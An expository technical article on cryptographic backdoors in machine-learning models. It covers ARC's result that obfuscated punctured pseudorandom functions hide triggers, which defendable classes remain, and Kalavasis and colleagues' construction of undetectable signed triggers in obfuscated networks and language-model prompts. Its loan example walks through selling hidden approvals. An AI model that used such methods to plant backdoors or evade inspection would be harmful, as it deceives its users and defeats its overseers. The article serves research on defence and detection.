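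In the game the attacker chooses a particular f, while this attacker chooses one at random. The result still holds, because if a defender wins 50.1% of rounds on average over all choices of f, it wins no more than 50.1% against at least one f. An attacker who knows the detection algorithm has unlimited time in the game to search for that f, but doesn't need to, because the defender already wins almost exactly half the rounds when the key is random. Without that search, the attack runs in polynomial time, so the attacker needs no more computing power than the defender.

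### Why the defender cannot tell

The defender receives either f with a random input x, or f∗ with the trigger x∗. Writing ≡ for identical distributions and ≈ for computationally indistinguishable ones, the proof is the chain

(f, x) ≡ (f, x∗) ≈ (f′, x∗) ≈ (f∗, x∗).

**From (f, x) to (f, x∗).** Both x and x∗ are uniformly random strings that don't depend on f, so the two pairs have the same distribution. This step needs no cryptographic assumption, but it does require the attacker to choose f before seeing x∗, since otherwise f could depend on x∗.

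The step from (f, x∗) to (f′, x∗) uses iO. The circuits behind f and f′ have the same size and give the same output on every input, so no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscations. This holds even though the defender also sees x∗, which is written into the circuit behind f′, because iO's guarantee applies even against someone who has both original circuits in full. In the formal definition, whoever generates the two circuits can pass extra information, called the program state, to whoever tries to tell their obfuscations apart. Here the program state is x∗.

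**From (f′, x∗) to (f∗, x∗).** Suppose a detector could tell f′ from f∗ with advantage α. Someone who has x∗, the punctured key, and a bit that is either b or a coin flip could write the bit into the circuit, obfuscate the circuit and run the detector on it. The obfuscated circuit is f′ if the bit is b, and is equally likely to be f′ or f∗ if the bit is a coin flip. The detector would therefore distinguish b from a coin flip with advantage α/2. But b looks random to anyone who holds only the punctured key, so α must be negligible.

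The last step also requires the obfuscator to run in polynomial time, because the person testing the bit has to run it. Without this requirement, the theorem would not need to assume that iO exists, because the alphabetical search that Barak and colleagues described is a perfect obfuscator except for its exponential running time. The attacker in ARC's game is allowed that much time, but the test would then take exponential time too, and a PRF is only secure against tests that run in polynomial time.

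The defender's chance of winning is 1/2 plus half its advantage in distinguishing the two ends of the chain. Suppose, for 256-bit inputs, that no algorithm within the defender's time limit has an advantage above 2^-80 against either the obfuscator or the generator G. The tree involves 512 replacements, so the advantage in distinguishing b from a coin flip is at most 512 × 2^-80 = 2^-71, and the advantage in distinguishing f′ from f∗ is at most twice that, or 2^-70. Adding 2^-80 for the obfuscator and halving the total gives a chance of winning of at most about 1/2 + 2^-71.

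The same chain also rules out static detection. If we drop the input from each pair, f and f∗ are still indistinguishable. Receiving the trigger doesn't help the defender, even though the defender no longer has to search for it.

Random testing does not help either. With 256-bit inputs, ε is 2^-256, or about 10^-77. Even if a tester compared f∗ with a trusted copy of f on 2^40 (about a trillion) random inputs, the chance of hitting the trigger would be only 2^-216. The defender in the game has the trigger but no trusted copy of f. It can also draw random inputs labelled by the function it holds, but these give it no new information, since it could pick random strings and run the circuit itself.

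The attacker could leave the full key in the circuit instead of puncturing it, and only add the instruction to return 1 − b on x∗. This circuit computes the same function as the one with the punctured key, so once the two are padded to equal size, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable. The released program would still contain the full key, but no efficient defender could use it to recover b. Puncturing is necessary only in the proof, to show that an equivalent circuit exists without the information needed to recover b.

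### What unlimited time would change

A defender with unlimited time wins this game easily. If it knows which PRF the attacker uses, it labels 20,000 random inputs with the function it holds, then tries the 2^256 possible keys until one reproduces every label. The sample contains the trigger with probability below 2^-241, so the labels are almost certainly f's own values even if the defender holds f∗, and the true key passes the test.

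Another key might also pass, but its function is unlikely to differ much from f. A key whose function disagrees with f on more than 1% of inputs reproduces all 20,000 labels with probability at most 0.99^20,000, or about 5 × 10^-88. There are about 10^77 keys, so the chance that any such key passes is below one in ten billion. So whichever key the defender finds, its function agrees with f on at least 99% of inputs. Since the trigger does not depend on f or on the sample, the defender can use this key to predict f's value at the given input and be right at least 99% of the time.

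The 20,000 labels therefore contain all the information the defender needs. As Bogdanov and Rosen note, the number of random examples needed to learn a PRF is only proportional to the length of its key. The defender still has to find the key, and a machine that checked 10^18 keys per second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all. There are cleverer methods than trying every key, but under the theorem's assumptions none that runs in polynomial time succeeds.

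An unlimited defender doesn't need to know that the original function is a PRF. It can use the vote that works for any class of bounded VC dimension d, which fails with probability at most 15dε. If every circuit in the class can be described in at most 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes, then d is at most 2^40, and the vote fails with probability below 2^-212. So the best confidence is almost 1 for an unlimited defender and barely above 1/2 for an efficient one.

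Any proof that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable must assume or prove that P differs from NP. If P were equal to NP, a defender could quickly find a circuit of the right size that matched all its labelled examples. With enough examples, such a circuit is almost certainly accurate on new inputs too, so polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently PAC learnable and hence efficiently defendable.

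A defender who holds the unpunctured key K can efficiently tell whether an input triggers the backdoor. It computes C_K on the input, which takes 256 applications of G for 256-bit inputs, and compares the result with the output of the circuit it received. It accepts if the outputs match and rejects if they differ, and it is always right. The backdoor is hidden only from defenders who lack a secret that the attacker had when building the circuit, which is why ARC hopes that access to a model's training process could help a defender.

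### What kind of function the attack needs

The attacker chooses both the original function f and the backdoored one, and it chooses an f that is already obfuscated. If honest developers released only readable circuits, the defender could detect the attacker from the obfuscation alone.

The original function is also useless for any ordinary task. If a consultancy delivered f to a bank, the model would approve about half of all applications, apparently at random. The bank would reject it after testing it on old applications, whether or not it had a backdoor. The consultancy could attach the PRF to an accurate model as an extra output bit, and the combined model would pass the test. But the trigger would then flip only the extra bit, which the bank has no reason to act on. The theorem leaves open whether an attacker can hide from a runtime defender a trigger that changes a useful decision.

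The input distribution is artificial too. The proof uses uniformly random inputs so that the trigger's probability and ε both equal 2^-n, but loan applications are not uniformly random 256-bit strings. The game lets the attacker choose the distribution, while a real attacker usually has to accept whatever inputs people send.

A class is not efficiently defendable if it contains even one family of functions that efficient defenders cannot handle. The result therefore carries over to any larger class, because the attacker can use the same circuits there. It does not carry over to smaller classes, and it gives no estimate of how many polynomial-size circuits could hide a backdoor.

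ARC agrees that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured PRF. ARC thinks a trained network could much more plausibly be "punctured and obfuscated" in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot explain how most networks work. The theorem offers little support for this looser version, because its proof depends on circuits that agree exactly on every input and on an obfuscator that is secure against every efficient algorithm. The fact that people find a network hard to read is much weaker evidence of security, because there may be an efficient method for reading it that nobody has found yet.

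## Which classes of functions can still be defended?

Obfuscation does not help an attacker whose original function f is easy to learn. The defence that learns from samples and takes a vote uses only the circuit's outputs, which obfuscation doesn't change. The proof requires f to belong to a learnable class and f∗ to agree with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. f∗ itself need not belong to a learnable class, and the attacker can deliver it as any circuit that the defender can run.

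Suppose the bank's honest model is a conjunction over 100 yes-or-no fields, such as a rule that approves applicants who have a job and have never defaulted. There are 3^100 such rules, because each field can be required to be "yes", required to be "no", or ignored. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) uses conjunctions as its first example of an efficiently learnable class. One simple learner starts with all 200 possible requirements and deletes each one that some approved application violates. For an overall failure probability of 1%, the standard bound gives about 140,000 examples per vote. With 922 votes, the defender runs the model about 130 million times. The defender then catches a random trigger in any obfuscated circuit, as long as the backdoor changes fewer than about one decision in 700,000.

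The same holds for a credit scorecard that compares a weighted sum with a cutoff, since linear programming can find weights that fit the examples. So if an efficient algorithm can learn a decision rule from examples, an efficient defender can catch a rare, random trigger that reverses the rule's decision. No comparable theorem covers neural networks in general. A defender would train new models on the original network's answers, and the defence would depend on how well that training worked.

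### Queries as well as samples

A defender who holds the circuit can also run it on inputs of its own choice, which learning theorists call making membership queries. These queries make some classes of functions much easier to learn. One such class is the k-juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of their n input bits. If 10 bits out of 1,024 matter, there are more than 10^23 possible sets of relevant bits. According to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm for learning juntas from uniformly random examples takes roughly n^(0.6k) steps, or about 10^18 in this case. A learner with queries can take two inputs that give different answers, change half of the bits in which they differ, and repeat until it finds a single bit that flips the answer. Each search takes about ten queries.

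Querying f∗ is also risky, because it might give false answers on exactly the inputs that the learner chooses. *Oblivious Defense* avoids this by using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which searches for sets of input bits whose parity (whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s) correlates with the output. Each query, taken alone, is a uniformly random input, so few queries get a false answer, and a few false answers cannot hide a strong correlation. The defender then measures the correlations again on correctly labelled examples and builds a clean model from them. For juntas of about log n bits and decision trees of about that depth, this is more efficient than learning a clean model from random examples alone. The method only queries the suspect model, so it still works if the model is obfuscated.

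### A class that is defendable but not learnable

A class can be defendable without being learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, in which every program can query the same uniformly random function from bit strings to single bits. Their class has one function f_K for each n-bit key K, and f_K(x) is the oracle's output on K followed by x. Each pair of key and input gives a different oracle query, so the class consists of 2^n independent random functions.

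A learner sees some of these answers and has to predict others. The examples don't help unless the learner finds the key, and a polynomial-time learner can try only a negligible fraction of the 2^n keys. Christiano and colleagues argue by counting hypotheses. An algorithm that runs for 1.5^n steps can output fewer than 2^(1.5^n) hypotheses, and the probability that a fixed hypothesis matches a random function on at least three quarters of inputs is at most exp(−2^(n−3)). For large n, this probability is so small that almost certainly none of the hypotheses matches that well.

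The defender, by contrast, can accept every input without looking at it. With n = 20, the class has about a million functions and 550 billion pairs. Two random functions disagree on about half of the million inputs, and the chance that any pair disagrees on fewer than 49% is below 10^-79. The attacker therefore has no second function close enough to f to serve as f∗. Choosing a non-uniform distribution doesn't help the attacker, because an input can be a trigger only if its probability is at most ε. The distribution then has to spread over many inputs, and the functions again disagree on those about half the time.

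Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived. The defender wins only because there is never a backdoor to detect. The class also depends on the oracle. Replacing the oracle with a fixed table of random bits would give an ordinary class of functions, but for n = 40 the table would have 2^80 entries, so no efficient program could use it.

The first problem goes away if each function in the class overwrites one value of a random function, and its description lists the key, the overwritten input and the new value. Under the uniform distribution, the attacker can then always insert a backdoor by overwriting the value at x∗. This may mean undoing an earlier overwrite elsewhere, so f∗ differs from f on at most two of the 2^n inputs. The defender reads the overwritten input from the description and rejects if it matches the input it received. A false alarm occurs only if a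 random input is the one that f already overwrote, which has probability 2^-n. The class is still too hard to learn, so this defence works faster than any learner could.

The functions in this class closely resemble those in the obfuscation attack, where the attacker flips one value of a pseudorandom function. But the descriptions in this class list the altered input openly, while the attack relies on a class that allows any circuit, including an obfuscated one. A learner sees only inputs and outputs, so learnability depends only on which functions a class contains. Defendability can also depend on how the class describes them, and a defence that relies on the description fails if the attacker can deliver the same function in another form.

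Christiano and colleagues conjecture that one-way functions are enough to build a class of quickly computable functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The obvious approach, replacing the oracle with a pseudorandom function, doesn't work for every pseudorandom function, because two different keys might give almost identical functions. For instance, one could extend the key of any pseudorandom function to specify one input whose output is overwritten. The result would still look random, since queries would almost never find that input, but keys that differed only in the overwritten input would give the attacker valid backdoors. The security definition doesn't exclude such pairs because it concerns a single random key.

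### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at each node, goes left or right depending on the bit's value, and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. Its size is its number of leaves. Christiano and colleagues assume uniformly random inputs for their result, so an input reaches a given leaf with probability 2^-k if the path to that leaf tests k different bits.

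The defender for decision trees runs the tree once on the given input and finds the leaf it reaches. If trees in the class have at most s leaves and the target failure probability is δ, the defender rejects the input when a random input would reach that leaf with probability at most δ/s. This works whenever ε is below δ²/s².

Take trees with at most 20 leaves and δ = 10%. The defender rejects at leaves with probability at most 1/200, which means a depth of 8 or more, and ε has to be below 1/40,000. Let f approve an application exactly when its first two bits are both 1. This tree has three leaves:

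- If the first bit is 0, it refuses. This leaf has probability 1/2.
- If the first two bits are 1 and 0, it refuses. This leaf has probability 1/4.
- If both are 1, it approves. This leaf also has probability 1/4.

Suppose the trigger starts with 0, so f refuses it. The attacker wants f∗ to approve it without changing more than one decision in 65,536. The attacker replaces the first leaf with a chain of 15 tests, which compare bits 2 to 16 of the input with those of the trigger. The tree approves if all of them match and refuses as soon as one doesn't. The new tree has 18 leaves, which is within the limit, and differs from f with probability 2^-16. But the trigger now ends at a leaf of depth 16, so the defender rejects the trigger.

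The attacker can't avoid this by arranging the tree differently. Consider all inputs that reach the same leaf as x∗ in f and also the same leaf as x∗ in f∗. The two trees disagree on every one of them, so together they have probability at most ε. These inputs only have to match x∗ on the bits that the two paths test. If the paths have depths k and k∗, the probability of a match is at least 2^-(k + k∗), so

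2^-(k + k∗) ≤ ε.

In the example, k is 1 and ε is 2^-16, so any valid f∗ must place the trigger at a depth of at least 15.

The defense still works if the attacker gives f deep leaves from the start so that depth no longer looks suspicious. The tree has at most 20 leaves, so the leaves with probability δ/s = 1/200 or less have a combined probability of at most 10%. This bounds the rate of false alarms. Because x∗ is random and the attacker chose f first, f also places x∗ at a leaf of probability above δ/s at least 90% of the time. In those cases, the inequality implies that the leaf x∗ reaches in f∗ has probability below ε/(δ/s), which is less than δ/s, so the defender rejects.

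The check takes about as long as a single evaluation of the tree and needs no samples, whereas any learner needs many. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. A tree with n leaves can compute any function of log n bits, so such an algorithm would also solve the hard problem of learning juntas. With queries, trees are efficiently learnable under the uniform distribution, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender can answer those queries itself. So if an attacker delivers a small tree as an obfuscated circuit, the defender can't see the leaves to run the check, but it can still use the slower defence of learning the tree from queries.

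The inequality also implies that functions that depend on at most log₂ n input bits (juntas) are trivial to defend under uniform inputs when ε is below 1/n². Two different functions of this kind disagree on at least 1/n² of all inputs, so no valid backdoor exists and the defender can accept everything. Yet no known algorithm learns these juntas from random examples in polynomial time.

The depth check can fail when input bits are correlated. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 copies of a random bit, with one copy at a random position flipped. Let f output the first bit. If the trigger's flipped copy is at position 700, the attacker makes f∗ output bit 700 instead. The two functions disagree on the trigger, but on only 2 in 1,000 random inputs. Both trees have two leaves of depth 1, so the depth check detects nothing, even though ε is small enough to meet the theorem's condition at δ = 10%.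 The class of single-bit functions is easy to learn, so the vote still defends it for small enough ε. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar fast checks exist for other functions that are constant on large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs.

### Thomas Read's formula

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how the function computes its answer on the given input. The depth check is their main example. ARC wants more mechanistic defences because it is interested in deceptive alignment. If training produced a deceptive model, new models trained to vote on its answers may have the same fault.

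After trees, the natural class to consider is Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use each gate's output only once. Each two-input gate can receive four patterns (00, 01, 10 and 11). A defender could estimate how often each pattern occurs on random inputs and reject any input that produces a very rare one. As with trees, the defender would rarely reject a random input. A formula with s gates has at most 4s patterns, so if the defender counts a pattern as rare when its probability is at most δ/(4s), a random input produces a rare pattern with probability at most δ. The tree argument also requires every trigger to produce a rare pattern, but a formula found by Thomas Read shows that this is not always the case.

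Read's original function is x_(n−1) AND x_n. Writing AND as multiplication and OR as ∨, the backdoored version for n = 4 is

f∗ = ((x1 ∨ x4x2)x2 ∨ x4x3)x3.

Multiplying out the inner bracket gives x1x2 ∨ x2x4, and the whole formula becomes x1x2x3 ∨ x2x3x4 ∨ x3x4. The middle term is redundant, because x3x4 is 1 whenever x2x3x4 is. So f∗ equals x1x2x3 ∨ x3x4, while f is x3x4. They differ only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0, so the trigger is 1110. The table shows the output of each of the six gates on the trigger.

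| Gate | Pattern on the trigger | Probability of that pattern on a random input | Output on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = x4 AND x2 | 01 | 1/4 | 0 |
| g2 = x1 OR g1 | 10 | 3/8 | 1 |
| g3 = g2 AND x2 | 11 | 3/8 | 1 |
| g4 = x4 AND x3 | 01 | 1/4 | 0 |
| g5 = g3 OR g4 | 10 | 1/4 | 1 |
| f∗ = g5 AND x3 | 11 | 5/16 | 1 |

With four bits, the trigger has probability 1/16, so nothing here is rare. But for longer inputs the trigger's probability falls to 2^-n, while every pattern at every gate keeps a probability of at least 1/8. The formula works in stages, one for each bit from x2 to x_(n−1). When the last bit is 1, each stage outputs its own bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When the last bit is 0, each stage outputs 1 only if all the bits so far are 1. The first case covers half of all random inputs and often produces the same patterns at each gate that the trigger does in the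 second case, so the trigger can't be detected by looking for rare patterns at individual gates.

Checking more than one gate at a time would expose this formula, because the trigger is the only input for which the last bit is 0 and the output is 1. A more elaborate formula might disguise such pairs too. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting the formula before checking it. In the form x1x2…x_(n−1) ∨ x_(n−1)x_n, the first term is 1 with probability only 2^-(n−1), so the defender can detect the trigger when it sets that term to 1.

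Multiplying out is impractical for some formulas, though. For example, (a1 ∨ b1)(a2 ∨ b2)…(a50 ∨ b50) has 99 gates but expands into 2^50 terms, about 10^15. For general circuits, indistinguishability obfuscation rules out any efficient rewriting that always reveals a hidden trigger, because a defender could use it to win a game that the theorem proves no efficient defender can win.

A related empirical method trains detectors on a model's internal features instead of on individual gates. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tests many such detectors, which flag inputs that differ substantially from those in the training environment. They distinguish these inputs well on some tasks but come with no guarantee against an attacker who knows how they work.

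### Circuits of logarithmic depth

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only like log n are efficiently defendable. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. This class lies between decision trees and general polynomial-size circuits. Its circuits compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas, so Read's example is an obstacle here too.

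Some shallower circuits are easier to defend. Servedio describes an algorithm that learns constant-depth circuits, with AND and OR gates that can take any number of inputs, from uniformly random examples. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows like a power of log n. The vote then gives a defence that is slower than polynomial but far faster than exhaustive search, for a correspondingly smaller ε.

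Circuits of logarithmic depth cannot be learned efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. Kearns and Valiant proved this using the RSA cryptosystem, in which anyone can compute x³ mod N but recovering x appears to require the prime factors of N. A learner could make its own examples by picking random values of x, cubing them modulo N, and recording each result with a bit of x. If it learned to predict that bit for new cubes, it could be used to compute cube roots modulo N, which is assumed to be hard.

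Someone who knows the factors of N can recover x by raising its cube y to a secret power d modulo N. With N = 5 × 11 = 55, d is 27. If x = 2, then y = 8, and the calculation is 8^27 mod 55. The usual method is to square 8 repeatedly and multiply some of the results. Modulo 55, the squarings give 9, 26, 16 and 36 for the powers 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the answer is 36 × 16 × 9 × 8 mod 55, which is 2.

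The squarings must happen one after another, so a circuit that performs them appears to need a depth proportional to the length of N. Kearns and Valiant therefore made the list of squares part of the input. This gives a learner no advantage, because it can compute the squares itself. The circuit then only has to multiply together the squares it needs, which it can do in logarithmic depth.

Learning is still hard when the learner can make queries and the inputs are uniform. Servedio cites a proof by Naor and Reingold that circuits of depth 5 made of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions, if factoring certain integers is hard. Ordinary gates can compute a majority in logarithmic depth, so the open class contains these functions too. *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) reports that if learning with errors (solving linear equations with small added noise) is hard, even quantum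 computers with queries cannot efficiently learn intersections of halfspaces. Very shallow threshold circuits can compute these intersections.

A defence for logarithmic depth would therefore have to work without learning the function. If one exists, it would give an example of a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge for further research.

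The attack on polynomial-size circuits doesn't settle whether logarithmic-depth circuits can be defended, because both f and f∗ have to belong to the class. The pseudorandom function in that attack applies a generator once per input bit, so its depth grows at least in proportion to the input length n. An attacker limited to logarithmic depth would need a pseudorandom function that stays within that depth with both its full key and a punctured key. The attacker would also need an obfuscator that outputs circuits of logarithmic depth, not just one that accepts them as input.

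Kearns and Valiant's trick of moving work into the input does not carry over directly. Their input can include the squares of y because these don't depend on the secret power. But the intermediate values of an obfuscated circuit depend on the circuit, and they generally differ between f and f∗. The attacker has to fix the input distribution before it sees the trigger, and so before it can build f∗. ARC thinks a private puncturable pseudorandom function might replace the obfuscator. This would avoid the need for shallow obfuscated code, but the attacker would still have to evaluate the function with the punctured key in logarithmic depth.

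## How are backdoors hidden in obfuscated neural networks and language models?

Christiano and colleagues' attack on runtime defenders starts from a pseudorandom function, which would be useless for judging loans. Kalavasis and colleagues start from a useful model instead. Suppose that honest firms obfuscate every network they train before releasing it. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, a dishonest firm can then add a backdoor to any trained network, and no efficient defender with white-box access can distinguish the result from an honest release. This theorem covers only static detection. Any input can be changed slightly to trigger the backdoor, so the consultancy in the loan example could sell approval to any customer.

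### A model that only fits its training data

In *Spoofing Generalization*, Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2021) had already used iO to disguise a bad model as a good one. They imagine a pharmaceutical company that runs a large trial of two drugs and publishes the results with a model that recommends a drug for each patient. The model fits every patient in the trial. Testing it on new patients would take another trial, so doctors would like to learn from its code whether it works outside the first one.

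Moitra and colleagues prove that detecting a faulty model can be infeasible. In their theorem, a coin flip decides which of two models is released. One is correct on every valid input, while the other is correct on the training data but on only half of all valid inputs. No efficient algorithm given the training data and the released code can tell which model was released with accuracy above 2/3.

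The construction relies on inputs that are easy to check but hard to produce. It uses a unique signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check a signature with a public key, and each message has exactly one valid signature. A valid input is a random string plus signatures of many short hashes (fingerprints) of that string. The doctors don't have the secret key, so they know only the signatures in the training data.

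Suppose someone alters a program to reject every input containing one particular unfamiliar signature, and a detector can identify the change even after obfuscation. Anyone could then use the detector to forge that signature. They would write a program that rejects such inputs only if the signature's first bit is 1. The program reads this bit from the input, so its author doesn't need to know the signature. This program computes the same function as the altered program if the bit is 1 and the original if it is 0, so the detector's answer reveals the bit. Repeating this for every bit gives the whole signature. The security of the signature scheme rules out such forgery, so no efficient detector can identify the change.

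The proof makes many such changes, one hash value at a time, until both models answer only on the training data. With 1,000 training examples, the hashes are 12 bits long, so each has 4,096 possible values. A new input therefore matches some training example on a given hash with probability at most 1,000/4,096, or about 24%. If inputs are 100-bit strings and the proof checks 100 hashes of each, the probability that even one new input has a match on every hash is at most 2^-100. If none does, the two restricted models compute the same function, and iO makes them indistinguishable.

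The example is artificial, since the correct answer on every valid input is 1. Twenty fresh test cases would also expose the bad model, which has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all. A backdoor has to survive such tests, so it must leave the model's outputs unchanged on almost all ordinary inputs. Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no cryptographic assumption, in which the company may use more computing time than the tester.

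### The honest obfuscated pipeline

Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the product of an honest obfuscated pipeline. An honest developer takes these steps:

1. Train a network by any method.
2. Convert the network into a Boolean circuit.
3. Obfuscate the circuit with iO.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network and release it.

A dishonest developer does the same, but inserts a backdoor into the circuit before obfuscating it.

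Kalavasis and colleagues compare the honest developer to Microsoft, which distributes Office as binary code and keeps the source code private. A firm that released an obfuscated model could protect its methods and leave its customers to pay for running the model. The researchers argue that successful obfuscation would reveal nothing beyond the model's answers. That is virtual black-box obfuscation, a stronger guarantee than iO provides. Obfuscation also doesn't stop attacks that use only the answers, such as inferring whether a person's record was in the training data. The benefit to an honest firm is therefore uncertain, but the theorem applies only if honest firms obfuscate their models.

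### From network to circuit and back

The network reads n numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It must be L-Lipschitz, meaning that if no input number changes by more than d, the score changes by at most L × d. With L = 10, for example, changing every field of a loan application by a thousandth of its range changes the score by at most 0.01.

The developer turns the network into a circuit by keeping the first k binary digits of each number and doing the network's arithmetic on them with logic gates. Dropping the later digits changes each number by less than 2^-k, so it changes the score by at most L/2^k. With L = 10 and k = 20, the score changes by less than 0.00001.

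Converting a circuit back into a network is harder. A circuit reads bits, and a bit jumps between 0 and 1 as a number crosses a boundary. The networks in the theorem use ReLU units, which output max(0, a) on input a, and such networks are continuous, so they cannot jump. But they can rise very steeply. To find the first binary digit of a number, the network subtracts 1/2, multiplies the result by a huge constant and clips it to the range from 0 to 1. It then removes the part it has found and continues with the next digit. For 0.6875, which is 0.1011 in binary, the steps are:

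- 0.6875 − 0.5 is positive, so the first digit is 1 and 0.1875 remains.
- 0.1875 − 0.25 is negative, so the second digit is 0.
- 0.1875 − 0.125 is positive, so the third digit is 1 and 0.0625 remains.
- 0.0625 − 0.0625 is zero, so the network outputs 0, although the fourth digit is 1.

The last step fails because 0.6875 lies exactly on a boundary. Slightly above a boundary, the network may output a fraction instead of a bit.

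Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a technique from earlier work on the complexity of gradient descent. The network makes 2n + 1 copies of the input and shifts each by a slightly different amount, up to half of 2^-k. It runs the circuit on every copy and outputs the median result. The spacing of the shifts ensures that each of the n numbers comes too close to a boundary in at most one copy. The network therefore reads at least n + 1 copies correctly, which is a majority, so the median lies between the lowest and highest results from those copies. An application with 64 fields requires 129 copies of the circuit.

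The remaining error depends on how much the circuit's score can change between neighbouring grid points. If that change is at most e, the new network's score is within 2e of the circuit's. For a circuit made from an L-Lipschitz network, e is at most 3L/2^k. An honest release then differs from the original network by at most 7L/2^k, or about 0.00007 in the example.

### The hidden test

The dishonest developer starts from the honest circuit C and a second circuit M with the behaviour it wants to hide. In the loan example, M approves everything. The developer divides the bits of an input x into three parts:

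- u contains the high-order digits of every field.
- v consists of 128 low-order digits.
- w consists of the remaining low-order digits, and has room for a digital signature.

The developer also creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures. It then picks a random 128-bit seed s and computes t = G(s), where G is a pseudorandom generator with 256-bit outputs. The backdoored circuit C∗ stores t and the public key, and computes

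C∗(x) = M(x) if G(v) = t and w is a valid signature of u,

C∗(x) = C(x) otherwise.

To turn an application into a trigger, the developer replaces v with s and w with a signature of u. Suppose an application has 64 fields of 20 binary digits each, and u consists of the first 10 digits of every field. The other 640 digits can then hold a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Replacing them changes each field by no more than 1/1,024 of its range, so a salary on a scale from $0 to $200,000 changes by less than $196. An ordinary application almost never passes the test on v.

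The backdoor must also still work after the conversion back to a network, and the rounding bound does not cover C∗. Changing the last digit of a trigger turns it back into an ordinary application, so the score can jump from 1 to 0.2 between neighbouring grid points. The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues applies the bound to C∗ anyway, but its conclusion still holds. Every trigger lies exactly on a grid point, and a shift of at most half a grid step leaves its first k digits unchanged. All the copies except the unshifted one therefore give M's output, so the median does too.

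### Why inspection cannot reveal the backdoor

The proof is a longer version of the earlier argument about the constant zero function with a hidden seed. Let C_r be the circuit C∗ with some 256-bit string r stored in place of t, so that C∗ is the same as C_G(s). Write O for the obfuscator and ≈ for computational indistinguishability. For a truly random r, the proof is the chain

O(C∗) ≈ O(C_r) ≈ O(C).

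As before, the first step follows from the security of the generator. For the second, a random r is one of G's outputs with probability at most 2^128/2^256 = 2^-128. If r is not an output, no v passes the test, so C_r gives the same answers as C, and iO hides which of the two was obfuscated if they have the same size.

Suppose no algorithm within the defender's time limit has an advantage above 2^-80 against either the generator or the obfuscator. Then the defender's advantage in distinguishing an honest release from a backdoored one is at most 2^-80 + 2^-80 + 2^-128, or about 2^-79. Converting both circuits back into networks doesn't help the defender, because anyone can do the conversion efficiently.

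The proof does not depend on what M does, because M never runs once the test is impossible to pass, so the developer can hide any behaviour. It also holds against a defender who knows both C and M. Even a bank with a readable copy of the honest network could not find an input on which the released network gives a different answer, since such an input would prove that the release was not an obfuscation of C.

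However, the circuits must be the same size before obfuscation, and C∗ contains M and the hidden test as well as C. The honest developer therefore has to pad C with idle gates. Moitra and colleagues include this padding in their proof, while Kalavasis and colleagues leave it implicit. Little padding is needed when M always approves, but M can also be a large model, and then honest firms would need a reason to add so many idle gates.

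### Why a hard puzzle is not enough

The equation G(v) = t is a puzzle that only the attacker can solve. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why a more familiar puzzle, the satisfiability problem, would not work in its place. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true, and no known efficient algorithm solves every case. The developer could put a formula into the circuit and have the circuit switch to M whenever part of the input satisfies it. The backdoored release would contain a formula with a solution, and the honest release would contain one without.

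Satisfiability is presumed to be hard in the worst case, which means that every efficient algorithm fails on some formulas, but different algorithms may fail on different ones. For any formula with a solution, there is a trivial algorithm that has the solution written into it and only needs to check it. An undetectable backdoor therefore needs a random way of choosing formulas that defeats all efficient algorithms at once, and the attacker must also know a solution to the chosen formula.

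A pseudorandom generator meets both requirements. One can write the equation G(v) = t as a logical formula, with variables for v and for the wires of a circuit that computes G. If the developer picks s and sets t = G(s), the developer knows a solution to the formula. If t is a random string, the formula almost never has a solution. The security of G means no efficient algorithm can tell these cases apart.

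### Selling approvals one at a time

Without the signature, the same 128-bit seed would work in every application, so a customer who bought one approval could copy it into a friend's file. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if seeing triggers doesn't help anyone produce new ones. In C∗, each trigger contains a signature of that file's own high-order digits, so the signature fails in a file with a noticeably different salary. To make a trigger for the friend's file, the customer would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible even for someone who has seen many valid ones. One-way functions are enough to build such a signature scheme, so this property adds no new assumption.

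The formal definition is weaker than this. It compares someone who can request triggers for inputs of their choice with someone who has only the model. Both try to produce two nearby inputs that the model labels differently, and the requests must not noticeably improve the chance of success. But someone with only the model can easily produce such a pair by starting from an approved application and a refused one, then repeatedly halving the difference between them until they nearly coincide. A backdoor could therefore satisfy the definition even if its triggers were easy to copy. The protection the consultancy needs comes directly from the signature scheme.

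The circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues define contains only the public key. Without obfuscation, the bank would see that there was a backdoor, but it still couldn't produce triggers. Kalavasis and colleagues nevertheless write that this protection also requires obfuscation, because a readable network would expose the secret signing key.

### Carrying the key in a prompt

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Tokens come from a finite list, so the conversion to a circuit needs no Lipschitz condition. But text has no low-order digits in which to hide a key. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has a steganographic function, which hides a message inside another text. It consists of an encoder σ and a decoder σ⁻¹ such that

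σ⁻¹(σ(p, m)) = m for every prompt p and every binary message m.

Their example uses spelling mistakes. The standard spelling of a word stands for 0, and a common misspelling stands for 1.

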